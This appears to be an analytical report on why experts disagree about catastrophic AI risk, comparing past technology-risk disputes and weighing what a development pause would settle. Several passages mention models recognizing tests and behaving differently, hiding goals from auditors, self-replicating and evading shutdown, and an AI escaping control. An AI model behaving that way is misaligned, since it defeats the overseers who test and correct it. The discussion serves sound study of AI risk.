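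Incentives explain the tournament's results less well. Many participants appeared under anonymous usernames, and nobody's pay depended on their own estimate for 2100. Experts therefore had little to gain from exaggerating, though their careers could still have shaped what they sincerely believed. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so track records cannot show which group was misled by its ties.

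### Cultural cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has studied a related process called cultural cognition, in which people fit their beliefs about a risk to the outlook of their group. This can make sense for an individual, because one voter's mistaken opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but the voter can lose friends by disagreeing with them about it.

In 2012 Kahan and colleagues published a survey of 1,540 American adults that measured scientific literacy, numeracy and concern about climate change. The best-informed respondents were slightly less worried on average, which suggests that a lack of knowledge does not explain the lack of concern. People with egalitarian values and people with hierarchical, individualist values disagreed most about climate change when their scientific literacy was highest. Teaching skeptics the vocabulary of AI safety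 might therefore do little to reduce their disagreement with people who worry about catastrophic risk.

In an earlier experiment, Kahan's group presented participants with fictional scientists who had excellent credentials. Participants were more willing to call a scientist an expert if the scientist's position suited their own cultural outlook. Two people could both sincerely defer to "the experts" on AI and their views could still diverge, because one has Hinton in mind and the other has LeCun.

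A later study casts doubt on the idea that skilled reasoners are the most biased. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. This research also has trouble separating loyalty to a group from ordinary differences in prior belief, as does research on biased assimilation. Most studies of motivated reasoning tested members of the public, who seldom have to act on their answers.

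Kahan's study of judges suggests that professional training can reduce the influence of cultural values on judgment. Members of the public divided along cultural lines over how to apply ambiguous laws, but the judges largely agreed with each other whatever their values. On the risks of climate change and marijuana, the same judges divided much as everyone else did, so their training seemed to protect them only within their own field. Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe requires judging both whether a training method generalizes and whether governments would respond to a warning in time. An AI researcher might similarly be reliable on the first question but no better than other people on the second.

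### Money and rivalry on both sides

A foundation that takes AI risk seriously will tend to fund people who agree with it, and a grantee who stops worrying may find the next grant harder to get. The same money pays for much of the evidence about the dispute. Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 collaboration and helped to choose its concerned participants. Some people who don't benefit from the funding also think the work deserves money. When tournament participants were asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the different risks, the superforecasters, few of whom worked in the field, also gave AI the largest share.

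Companies and investors have far more money at stake. The founders of Mechanize, who wrote the fullest case against Yudkowsky and Soares, would be worse off if AI development halted. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Some industry money goes to the other side, including $20 million that Anthropic gave in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

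Academics compete for attention, students and research money, so a researcher who studies present harms such as discrimination or misinformation may see extinction risk as a competing topic. One of Field's respondents wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" and not AI destroying humanity. That may be a considered judgment, but we would also expect it from someone defending a neglected subject. Safety researchers have a similar motive to describe present harms as a distraction.

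Critics can find a motive for whatever an AI executive says about risk. They can attribute reassurance to concern for the share price, and a warning of extinction to a wish to advertise a powerful product or to win rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. An incentive that would explain either statement gives us no reason to expect one over the other. In Field's survey, industry respondents were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, as their employers' interests would suggest, but they were also the group that most firmly rejected the idea that safety work wastes time.

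### What a motive does to testimony

An expert's word is weaker evidence when they have a motive for holding the belief, though the motive doesn't make the belief false. Suppose an expert with no stake would warn of a danger 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. The warning has a likelihood ratio of 4. If a motive led the expert to warn half the time regardless of the evidence, those rates would rise to 90% and 60%, and the ratio would fall to 1.5.

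| | If the danger is real | If it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert warns | 90% | 60% | 1.5 for danger |
| Expert reassures | 10% | 40% | 4 for safety |

A motive to warn cuts the value of an expert's warning from 4 to 1.5, but the expert's reassurance still counts as much as it would from someone with no stake. If the motive is to reassure, reassurance loses value and a warning keeps its full weight. A statement against the speaker's interest is therefore worth more than one that serves it, provided that we have identified the interest correctly.

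Trust among experts also weakens their testimony as evidence. If nine experts hold a view because they respect a tenth, the ten statements together provide little more evidence than one. The nine may be sensible to defer, but a listener who counts all ten as independent will be far too confident.

### Staff who doubt their own companies

Employees of AI companies usually hold equity, so they have a financial reason to want new models released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

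Employees with equity have a financial incentive to believe release is safe, so their equity gives us no reason to discount these doubts. Selection doesn't fully explain the doubts either. Anthropic in particular has attracted people who were already worried about AI, but Mills describes people who "no longer" think release is safe, and selection can't explain why someone already on the staff changed their mind. The employees probably learned something from tests that outsiders haven't seen, and also picked up some of the worry from colleagues.

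More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but few for companies of this size, and alarmed people have more reason than others to call a reporter. An employee who doubts that a model is safe to release also may not expect a catastrophe, and might mainly fear that criminals would misuse it. Money isn't the only interest involved either, since expressing worry may improve someone's standing among colleagues who value caution.

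Motives are harder to judge when the facts are in dispute, as they are over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said that talking to METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, was his job, and that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with it. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. Their letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

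OpenAI and the researchers each gave an account that favors them, and both have reputations to protect. The company has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge the accounts. The three posted their letter after losing their jobs, so they risked less than they would have a month earlier.

The dismissals may still change how we should read other employees' silence. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. Suppose half of all worried employees used to speak up, and those who weren't worried stayed silent. An unworried employee was then twice as likely to be silent as a worried one. If only a tenth of worried employees now speak up, that ratio falls to about 1.1, and silence is almost no evidence of whether someone is worried. This would be true even if OpenAI's account is correct, as long as employees believe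 speaking up is risky.

### How much of the gap this could explain

Differences in whom people trust could in principle explain a very large gap between their estimates. If two people start with the same odds, and one treats the views of four independent experts as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 each while the other ignores them, their odds will end up 256 times apart. That is more than the final gap between the medians in the 2023 collaboration. The change was much smaller but still large for the forum writer who cut their estimate from 37.5% to 3.38% in 2025, partly because insiders and good forecasters seemed calm. Their odds fell about 17-fold.

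Trust and the other social explanations probably account for much less. The collaboration's organizers chose its two groups because they disagreed, so the size of that gap is weak evidence of how professional ties affect experts in general. In the 2022 tournament, ties to effective altruism could plausibly account for a third to a half of the gap over extinction from any cause, if attendees' estimates were five to ten times as high as other people's. Field's survey can't provide a comparable figure for AI, because it measured agreement with statements and did not follow anyone over time.

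No published study appears to have recorded researchers' risk estimates before they entered AI safety and again some years later, or compared company employees' estimates with the value of their shares. Fellowship programs could run the first kind of study fairly cheaply by asking every applicant for an estimate, then asking all of them again three years later, including those they rejected. If applicants' first estimates differed from those of other researchers, that would suggest that people's existing views affect whether they apply. Acceptance is partly luck for applicants near the cutoff, so a difference that appeared later between those narrowly accepted and those narrowly rejected would be due to joining the field. Separating the influence of pay from that of colleagues would require another comparison, such as employees' confidential estimates before and after they sold their shares.

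## How past disputes over technological risk ended

Scientists in other fields have also had careers, funders and loyalties at stake while they argued about a dangerous technology, and some of their arguments still ended. Most experts came to agree about recombinant DNA within about five years and about the ozone layer within fourteen. Experts still disagree about low doses of radiation after about seventy years, and they have settled only part of the question on climate change and reactor accidents.

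### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this "recombinant DNA" in bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some researchers worried that a strain carrying a toxin gene or DNA from a tumor virus might escape and spread. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off the riskiest experiments, and laboratories largely complied.

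The group also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues wrote in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that its purpose was to review scientific progress and discuss how to deal with the potential hazards. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* concluded that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set strict rules for the research it funded.

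Scientists disagreed widely at the time. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon regretted it and dismissed the danger. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned that nobody could retrieve a new form of life once it had escaped.

Relevant evidence arrived quickly. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss had at first wanted a broader halt, but after more than a year of work on a weakened strain of *E. coli*, he wrote to NIH's director in April 1977 that putting foreign DNA into the standard laboratory bacteria posed essentially no danger to people. Two months later, specialists in gut infections met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that the usual laboratory strain, K-12, could not accidentally become an epidemic germ because it lacked several separate abilities that such a germ needs. In 1979 NIH scientists reported that K-12 carrying the DNA of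 a mouse virus was far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. A few critics thought the experiments had revealed a new route of infection, but most biologists found them reassuring. NIH began loosening its rules that year and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

The work on E. coli K-12 was stronger evidence than a clean safety record alone would have been, because it tested the steps that an epidemic would have required. If 1,000 laboratory-years pass without an illness, we can be 95% confident that the rate of illness is below about 3 per 1,000 laboratory-years, but that doesn't rule out a rare disaster.

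The agreement also covered a narrow question. Asilomar's organizers had left biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes off the agenda. Graham (1987), in *How history and politics affect closure in biomedical discussions*, notes that Americans in those years worried most that researchers might accidentally make a dangerous germ and let it escape, while leading Soviet biologists had different concerns. Experiments on K-12 could address the American worry but not the others.

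### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms:

Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

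ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

The chlorine comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Manufacturers of CFCs called the theory that these chemicals deplete ozone untested. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed people's health by depleting ozone. For a decade most of the evidence came from models, whose results kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. A skeptic in 1984 could reasonably have thought that the problem was shrinking.

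In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted this. Scientists proposed three explanations, each of which implied something different about the air inside the ozone hole.

| Explanation | What instruments should find in the hole |
|---|---|
| Chlorine from CFCs destroys the ozone | Very high chlorine monoxide (ClO) |
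| An active sun creates nitrogen compounds that destroy it | Very high nitrogen oxides |
| Rising air brings ozone-poor air from below | Upward movement and gases typical of lower altitudes |

NASA flew research aircraft into the Antarctic ozone hole in August and September 1987. Their instruments measured at least a hundred times the usual level of chlorine monoxide, while nitrogen oxides were low and the air was not rising. On August 23 the region had high chlorine monoxide, but most of its ozone remained. By September 16 the ozone had dropped sharply, almost exactly where the chlorine monoxide rose.

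Few experts doubted the cause after that. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman still told US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Less than three weeks later, after an international panel reported ozone losses outside Antarctica too, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Governments did not wait for this evidence before limiting CFCs. They signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, the same day as the flight that produced the clearest measurements. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, writes that diplomats were open to cuts before scientists had answered the main questions, and that DuPont had invented alternatives it could sell. The measurements therefore explain the experts' agreement better than they explain the treaty.

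### Climate sensitivity and the cause of warming

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range in its first three reports, raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, and went back to 1.5°C in 2013 after studies of recent warming produced lower estimates. It first gave a clearly narrower range, 2.5 to 4°C, in 2021.

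Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Doubling carbon dioxide would by itself cause about 1.2°C of warming, but warming also changes clouds, ice and water vapor, which feed back on the temperature. If *f* is the combined strength of these feedbacks, then

sensitivity = 1.2°C / (1 − *f*)

If *f* is 0.6, the sensitivity is 3°C. An error of 0.1 in either direction changes that to 2.4°C or 4°C. Scientists could therefore learn a lot about individual feedbacks and still have a wide range of sensitivity estimates, especially on the high side.

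Sarewitz draws on a different explanation, in which modelers in a politically heated field kept the range stable through negotiation because changing it would have had political consequences. The range he describes was the spread between models and had no stated probability. Other methods gave wider ranges, including one with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 9.3°C. Sarewitz also served on a US National Research Council panel that warned in its draft report of "no guarantee that further research will soon reduce the uncertainty" in climate projections. Reviewers objected, and the panel had to remove its whole discussion of uncertainty before the council would publish the report.

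The range later narrowed even though climate policy had become no less contentious, which counts against the view that politics alone had held it in place. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of feedbacks, the record of recent warming and evidence from ancient climates. All three were hard to reconcile with a sensitivity below 2°C, and the ancient climates gave the strongest evidence against one above 4.5°C. Combining them narrowed the estimate to a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C, because each kind of evidence had different weaknesses.

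Experts agreed much sooner that people were causing the warming. In 1995 the IPCC reported a "discernible human influence" on climate. In 2001 it called human activity the likely main cause of recent warming, and it raised this to very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013. In 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. Everyone could check the claim against a growing temperature record. Satellite data had seemed to show much less warming in the lower atmosphere than thermometers showed at the surface, but in 2005 researchers traced much of the difference to errors in correcting for the satellites' drifting orbits.

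The politics of climate change did not follow expert opinion. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010) observed that the political controversy was more bitter than ever after 20 years and $25 billion of government-sponsored research.

### Low-dose radiation

Experts agree that large doses of radiation cause cancer. Their dispute is about small ones, such as the dose from a medical scan. The linear no-threshold model, which regulators have used in some form since the 1950s, assumes that

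extra cancer risk = constant × dose

so that even the smallest dose adds some risk. Some critics think that doses below a certain threshold are harmless, or even beneficial, because cells repair the damage. Others think the model understates the risk from small doses.

The main evidence comes from studies of survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies estimated that a dose of 100 millisieverts, roughly thirty years of natural background radiation in the United States, would cause about one extra cancer per 100 people. About 42 of the 100 would develop cancer anyway. If the risk is proportional to the dose, 1 millisievert causes about one extra cancer per 10,000 people.

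If 10 million people each received 1 millisievert of radiation, the linear model would predict 1,000 extra cancers and a threshold model would predict none. About 4.2 million of these people would develop cancer anyway, and that number would vary by about 1,600 through chance alone, so even a perfect count could not reliably distinguish the two models. Detecting an effect one tenth as large requires about a hundred times as many people, and small differences in smoking could still hide the effect or produce a similar one.

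Decades of data have not produced agreement about the cancer risk from low doses of radiation. In 2005 the French academies of sciences and medicine questioned the use of the linear model at low doses. A year later a US committee endorsed the model after reviewing much the same research. A 2023 study of more than 300,000 nuclear workers found that cancer deaths rose with dose even among people with low exposures, but the study had no direct records of who smoked.

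Regulators still needed a rule, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) turned down petitions to abandon the linear model in 2021. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider it. The model came back into question because policy changed, without any decisive new measurement.

### Reactor accidents

In the early 1970s no large commercial reactor had melted down, so engineers had to calculate the risk. The Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted nuclear power, paid for a three-year study under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team used fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident. If two pumps each fail once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. But if a fire or other shared cause also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling both, the risk of losing both pumps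 is 11 times as high.

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation, and its summary compared the danger of a serious accident with that from meteors. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* described the study as the work of sixty scientists. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) disputed its conclusions in detail. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, no regulatory report had ever had a harsher reception.

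The NRC asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the Rasmussen report. The committee included Frank von Hippel, a critic of the report, and Walter Loewenstein, who worked for the electric utilities' research institute, EPRI. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not say whether the estimated meltdown rate was too high or too low, but were sure that the report understated its uncertainty. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, they also praised the method and criticized the summary's "soothing tones". Members from opposing sides had agreed that the estimate was less certain than it looked, though they did not agree on a better one. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* disputed this, arguing that the figures were most likely quite pessimistic and could be too optimistic by a factor of no more than four.

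In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the summary. On March 28 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though engineers did not learn this until the 1980s. The containment building held, and people nearby received an average radiation dose of only about a hundredth of a millisievert.

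Supporters and opponents of nuclear power both found evidence for their views in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Supporters could say that the reactor had suffered one of its worst possible failures and hardly harmed anyone, while opponents could say that a disaster the industry had called nearly impossible had almost happened. When the President's commission on the accident reported that autumn, the industry was relieved that it did not call for a halt to new plants, and critics welcomed its harsh words about the utility, the manufacturers and the regulator. In 1991 the psychologist Scott Plous reported experiments in which supporters and opponents of a technology read the same account of a breakdown that stopped short of catastrophe. Supporters tended to focus on the safeguards that had worked, and opponents on the failure itself.

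The accident supported opposite views of the Rasmussen report. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded from the report's own figures that the industry should have expected an accident of this type within its first 400 reactor-years. The report's reputation among engineers recovered because it had identified small leaks and operator error as important dangers. But the chance of a meltdown within 400 reactor-years was only 2% if the true rate was one in 20,000 reactor-years, and 18%, about nine times as high, if it was one in 2,000.

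That should have raised most people's estimates of how often cores melt. The danger to the public also depends on a second factor:

risk of a large release = chance of a meltdown × chance that the containment fails

Three Mile Island was bad news about the first factor and good news about the second, so people who weighted them differently could reasonably change their views in opposite directions. Experts converged on the method, but not on whether nuclear power was safe enough. By 1982 the NRC's chairman considered this kind of risk assessment important for licensing, regulation and new designs.

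### Two accounts of why disputes end

Engelhardt and Caplan (1987), in *Scientific controversies*, brought together historians, philosophers and scientists to study how controversies reach "closure". In their classification, a dispute can end because one side has the better evidence and argument, the parties negotiate a settlement, people lose interest, a consensus forms without a decisive argument, or someone with authority stops it. Beauchamp (1987), in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, points out that a controversy can therefore end without anyone having found the truth.

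The five cases show several of these endings, sometimes in the same dispute. Evidence ended the experts' argument about CFCs, and negotiation produced the treaty. Evidence also did much to end the recombinant DNA dispute, but it helped that biologists lost interest in the dispute as they moved on to using the technique and an industry grew up around it. Regulators' use of the linear model is a practical settlement of a question scientists have not resolved. The US argument over reactors became much less urgent after 1978, when utilities stopped ordering new ones for decades, partly because of cost.

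People can also disagree about how a dispute ended. The chemist Linus Pauling claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could help control cancer. Two clinical trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit, and the usual account is that this evidence refuted his claim. Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards argued in 1995 that the trials did not test Pauling's specific claims, and that the medical profession ended the dispute by denying him a platform and blocking further trials. Their account makes the evidence look weaker than most doctors thought it was, but it is still a useful warning that silence from one side doesn't prove agreement.

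Engelhardt and Caplan separate the factual dispute from the social dispute around it, so that research can settle the first even if the second continues. Sarewitz doubts that the two can be separated so neatly. He argues that nature is complex enough for people to find respectable facts to support many political positions, which he calls an "excess of objectivity". If people disagree about what they want, more research gives each side more facts to cite.

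He also thinks scientists' training affects which dangers they notice. In 2001 two ecologists reported that genes from engineered corn had entered native Mexican varieties. A geneticist who engineered crops called the work worthless because it relied on a preliminary test. An ecologist who studied how genes spread saw the same flaws but thought half of the paper was well supported. The two camps in the AI dispute may differ similarly, since superforecasters practice reasoning from past frequencies and safety researchers practice looking for ways a system could fail.

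Sarewitz's best example of research widening uncertainty is Yucca Mountain, the proposed US nuclear waste site in Nevada. The table shows how the estimated rate of water seepage through the mountain's rock changed.

| Period | Estimated flow per year |
|---|---|
| Early 1980s | 4 to 10 mm |
| Following decade or so | 0.1 to 1 mm |
| After direct sampling from a tunnel | 1 to 30 mm |

The Department of Energy, which wanted to build the site, sponsored the research for over a decade, and the narrow middle range became conventional wisdom. Outside reviewers then pushed the department to dig a tunnel. Samples from the tunnel contained isotopes from Cold War bomb tests, which meant some water had traveled 300 meters down in less than 50 years. Later attempts to repeat the analysis gave inconsistent results.

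This example supports a different lesson from the one about values, because the early agreement was premature and a better measurement exposed it. AI companies run many of the most important tests on their own models, so agreement among their staff could be premature for the same reason.

Sarewitz's account explains public controversies better than it explains experts' probabilities. Experts came to agree about CFCs and the cause of global warming even though a lot of money and political power was at stake. Different values also can't easily explain why the two AI camps give different probabilities, since both regard extinction as unacceptable. Values matter more when people decide how much risk to accept.

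### Four conditions that went with narrowing

Experts' estimates converged most where feedback came quickly, both sides accepted the same measurement, failures left time to learn, and people agreed beforehand on what a result would mean. The judgments in the table are rough and were made with hindsight. The table lists the two questions in the climate case separately.

| Dispute | Quick feedback | Shared measurement | Survivable failures | Agreement on what a result means | Expert estimates |
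|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Mostly | Yes, as it turned out | Mostly | Converged in about five years |
| Ozone and CFCs | Only after 1985 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 1987 | Converged soon after the flights |
| Cause of global warming | No | Yes, after corrections | Yes so far | Mostly | Converged over decades |
| Climate sensitivity | No | Partly | Yes so far | Partly | Range halved in 42 years |
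| Low-dose radiation | No | Not at low doses | Yes | No | Still divided |
| Reactor accidents | No, serious ones are rare | Partly | Yes | No | Converged on the method only |

A shared measurement and agreement on what it meant best distinguish the disputes that experts resolved from those they did not. All of these disputes involved survivable failures, so such failures were not enough to produce agreement. Experts agreed about the cause of global warming after decades of slow measurement, so quick feedback was not strictly necessary.

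These five cases are a selection of famous disputes that ended differently, so they are useful for comparing possible outcomes but can't be used to estimate what share of disputes narrow. With so few cases, other explanations fit as well. Ozone depletion, for example, also had a single main cause, and CFCs had a profitable substitute. Any such list is also biased because it can't include a dispute that ended with no one left to study it. The cases don't favor either camp's conclusion, since experts became less worried about recombinant DNA and more worried about CFCs.

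### Which conditions AI risk meets

Feedback on AI's capabilities arrives within months, and both sides increasingly accept the same evidence of them, such as a checked mathematical proof or the length of the software tasks a model can finish. Experts and superforecasters have also converged most in their forecasts of how important AI will be and when it will arrive.

Experts get almost no feedback on their estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose one person puts the risk at 20% by 2100 and another at 0.12%, and both spread it evenly over the remaining years. A decade without a catastrophe would be only about 3% more likely on the second view than on the first. As in the dispute over small doses of radiation, both views predict nearly the same observations for a long time.

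The radiation and AI disputes are also both about extrapolation. Scientists have good data on the effects of large radiation doses but disagree about how far those findings apply to smaller ones. AI researchers have growing data on systems that can't take power, and they disagree about how far it applies to systems that could. More data from the observable range helps only if both sides agree on how to extrapolate from it. Behavioral tests don't yet provide a shared measure of the danger, because a model may recognize a test and behave differently.

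AI failures so far, including the July 2026 break-in, have been survivable, but the failure that the concerned camp fears most would leave nobody able to correct it. Chargaff had a similar fear about escaped bacteria. Biologists could answer him by testing whether a weakened strain had the abilities it would need to cause an epidemic. An equivalent test for AI would have to show that a system lacks an ability it would need to take power, and the finding would be out of date as soon as a more capable system had that ability.

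The AI camps also mostly lack agreement on what a result would mean. As with Three Mile Island, people drew opposite lessons from the break-in, partly because they disagreed about whether the repairs would work. The 2023 collaboration had both camps record what future events would mean to them, but it found no question whose answer was likely to close much of the gap. The ozone researchers had an easier task, because their three theories implied different gases in the same air. The AI camps would need a similar measurement, one for which their theories of *danger* predict different results and which researchers can make on systems too weak to take power.

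## What a delay would and would not settle

Companies and campaigners usually present a slowdown in AI development as time to make the technology safer, but it could also give experts time to find out who is right about the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not deceive people or attack computers to any significant degree, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Whether that time would also bring the two camps closer depends on what it takes to resolve their cruxes.

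### What resolves each crux

Some cruxes resolve as time passes, whatever AI developers do. Resolving others requires systems more capable than today's, widespread use of AI, or research on existing systems.

| What resolves the crux | Two examples | Effect of a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time alone | Whether two major powers go to war; whether the US requires testing before deployment | Little, and waiting can use the delay up |
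| Research on existing systems | Whether newer models behave better in tests because of training or because they recognize the tests; whether auditors can find a goal hidden in a model | More answers before stronger systems arrive |
| More capable systems | Whether models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown; whether progress speeds up sharply once AI does the research unaided | Postpones the answer |
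| Deployment | Whether world output grows more than 15% in a year; whether smaller AI disasters lead to protective rules in time | Postpones the answer |

A pause can end before lawmakers have finished the work it was meant to allow. If a testing law takes three years to pass, a one-year pause meant to make time for it will end before the law passes.

The 2023 participants expected the crux about self-replication and shutdown to narrow disagreement most, but resolving it probably requires more capable systems. A pause would delay the answer and could also make it uninformative. The concerned group planned to worry less if the answer was still no in 2030. But if development had stopped in the meantime, the answer would almost certainly be no whether AI was safe or dangerous, so it should reassure nobody. During a slowdown, such questions would be more useful if they specified a level of capability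 instead of a date.

Research on existing systems would also inform the concerned group more than the skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about alignment research, while the skeptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Skeptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to real demonstrations. A year of successful alignment work could therefore narrow the gap mostly by reassuring concerned people, but a year of failed work could widen it, since concerned people would become more worried and many skeptics would still be waiting for a demonstration.

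The estimates can also converge without anyone learning anything new about AI. Based on the 2023 participants' answers, an enforced international pause would have shrunk the gap between the two groups' medians from about 25 percentage points to 9, mainly because the concerned group expected a pause to make the world safer. The groups could still disagree just as much about what would happen if development resumed at full speed.

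However, a pause could give direct evidence about how well society will respond to the danger, which Rosenberg and colleagues list as one of the main sources of disagreement. If rival governments agreed on a pause and enforced it, everyone would learn something about that.

More research doesn't guarantee agreement, even about systems that already exist. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reported that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Skeptics and concerned people outside the company can't examine that evidence, so they have to decide how far to trust METR's reading of it.

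### How much of the gap ten cruxes would close

The best question from the 2023 collaboration would remove about 5% of the disagreement for a typical pair, on average over its possible answers. If ten equally good questions resolved independently, and each removed 5% of whatever disagreement was left, the share remaining would be

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

A gap of 22.7 percentage points would shrink to about 13.6. Halving the gap would take 14 such questions, and removing nine tenths of it would take 45. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions.

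| Assumption | Share of the gap remaining |
|---|---|
| Ten independent questions remove 5% each | 60% |
| The best removes 5% and the other nine remove 1% each | 87% |
| The ten overlap so much that they are worth only three | 86% |
| Eight remove 5% each and two add 5% each | 73% |
| Ten better questions remove 15% each | 20% |

The 60% figure could easily be too optimistic. It is calculated as if all ten questions were as good as the best one that 22 people found in eight weeks. Many cruxes are also correlated, since faster AI progress in general would make the answer to several of them yes. And some cruxes are divergent, like the one about the five alignment researchers.

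The 5% estimate could be too pessimistic if people get better at writing questions. The 2023 project was an early attempt, and later interviews with experts showed that people can write much better questions than the popular ones. Surprises matter too, because the 5% is an average dominated by the answer that both camps expect. A yes to the question on self-replication and shutdown would take the median skeptic from 0.1% to 1% and leave the concerned median at about 25%. The ratio of the odds would fall from 333 to 33, removing about 40% of the log-odds gap, although the gap in percentage points would barely change. Several developments can also arrive together and move people further than any one of them would alone, as the mathematical results of autumn 2026 did for Christiano.

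If researchers could resolve four of the ten cruxes using existing systems, and did so during a delay, about 81% of the gap would remain, compared with about 60% if they resolved all ten. Resolving the other six would require stronger systems, deployment or outside events.

### Agreeing on action without agreeing on the risk

People don't need the same probability to support the same policy. If an action would prevent a catastrophe, it is worth taking when

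probability of catastrophe > cost of acting / loss from catastrophe

The right-hand side is a threshold, and two people agree about what to do whenever their probabilities fall on the same side of it.

| Threshold | Person at 0.1% | Person at 20% | Likelihood ratio the skeptic needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Acts | Acts | None |
| 1% | Doesn't act | Acts | About 10 |
| 5% | Doesn't act | Acts | About 50 |

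At the 5% threshold, the concerned person could also come to agree with the skeptic. This would take much weaker evidence, since evidence about five times as likely in a safe world as in an unsafe one would lower the concerned person's estimate from 20% to just below 5%.

Real policies rarely remove the whole risk. If a measure with a threshold of 0.05% would prevent only a tenth of catastrophes, the threshold rises to 0.5%, and the person who puts the risk at 0.1% no longer supports it. Amodei also thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a long delay would mean more deaths from those diseases. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay led to 10 million deaths, or about 0.12% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points.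 Someone who puts that chance at 20% would support the delay if it removed more than about 0.6% of the risk, while someone at 0.1% would oppose it even if it removed all of the risk, unless they also gave weight to future generations.

Many of the 2023 skeptics thought the risk was high enough to act on. Some called 1% a high risk or wanted the same policy at 1% as at 25%, and one described the overall risk as "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". But they didn't say what they would give up to reduce it, and disagreement is most likely on that point.

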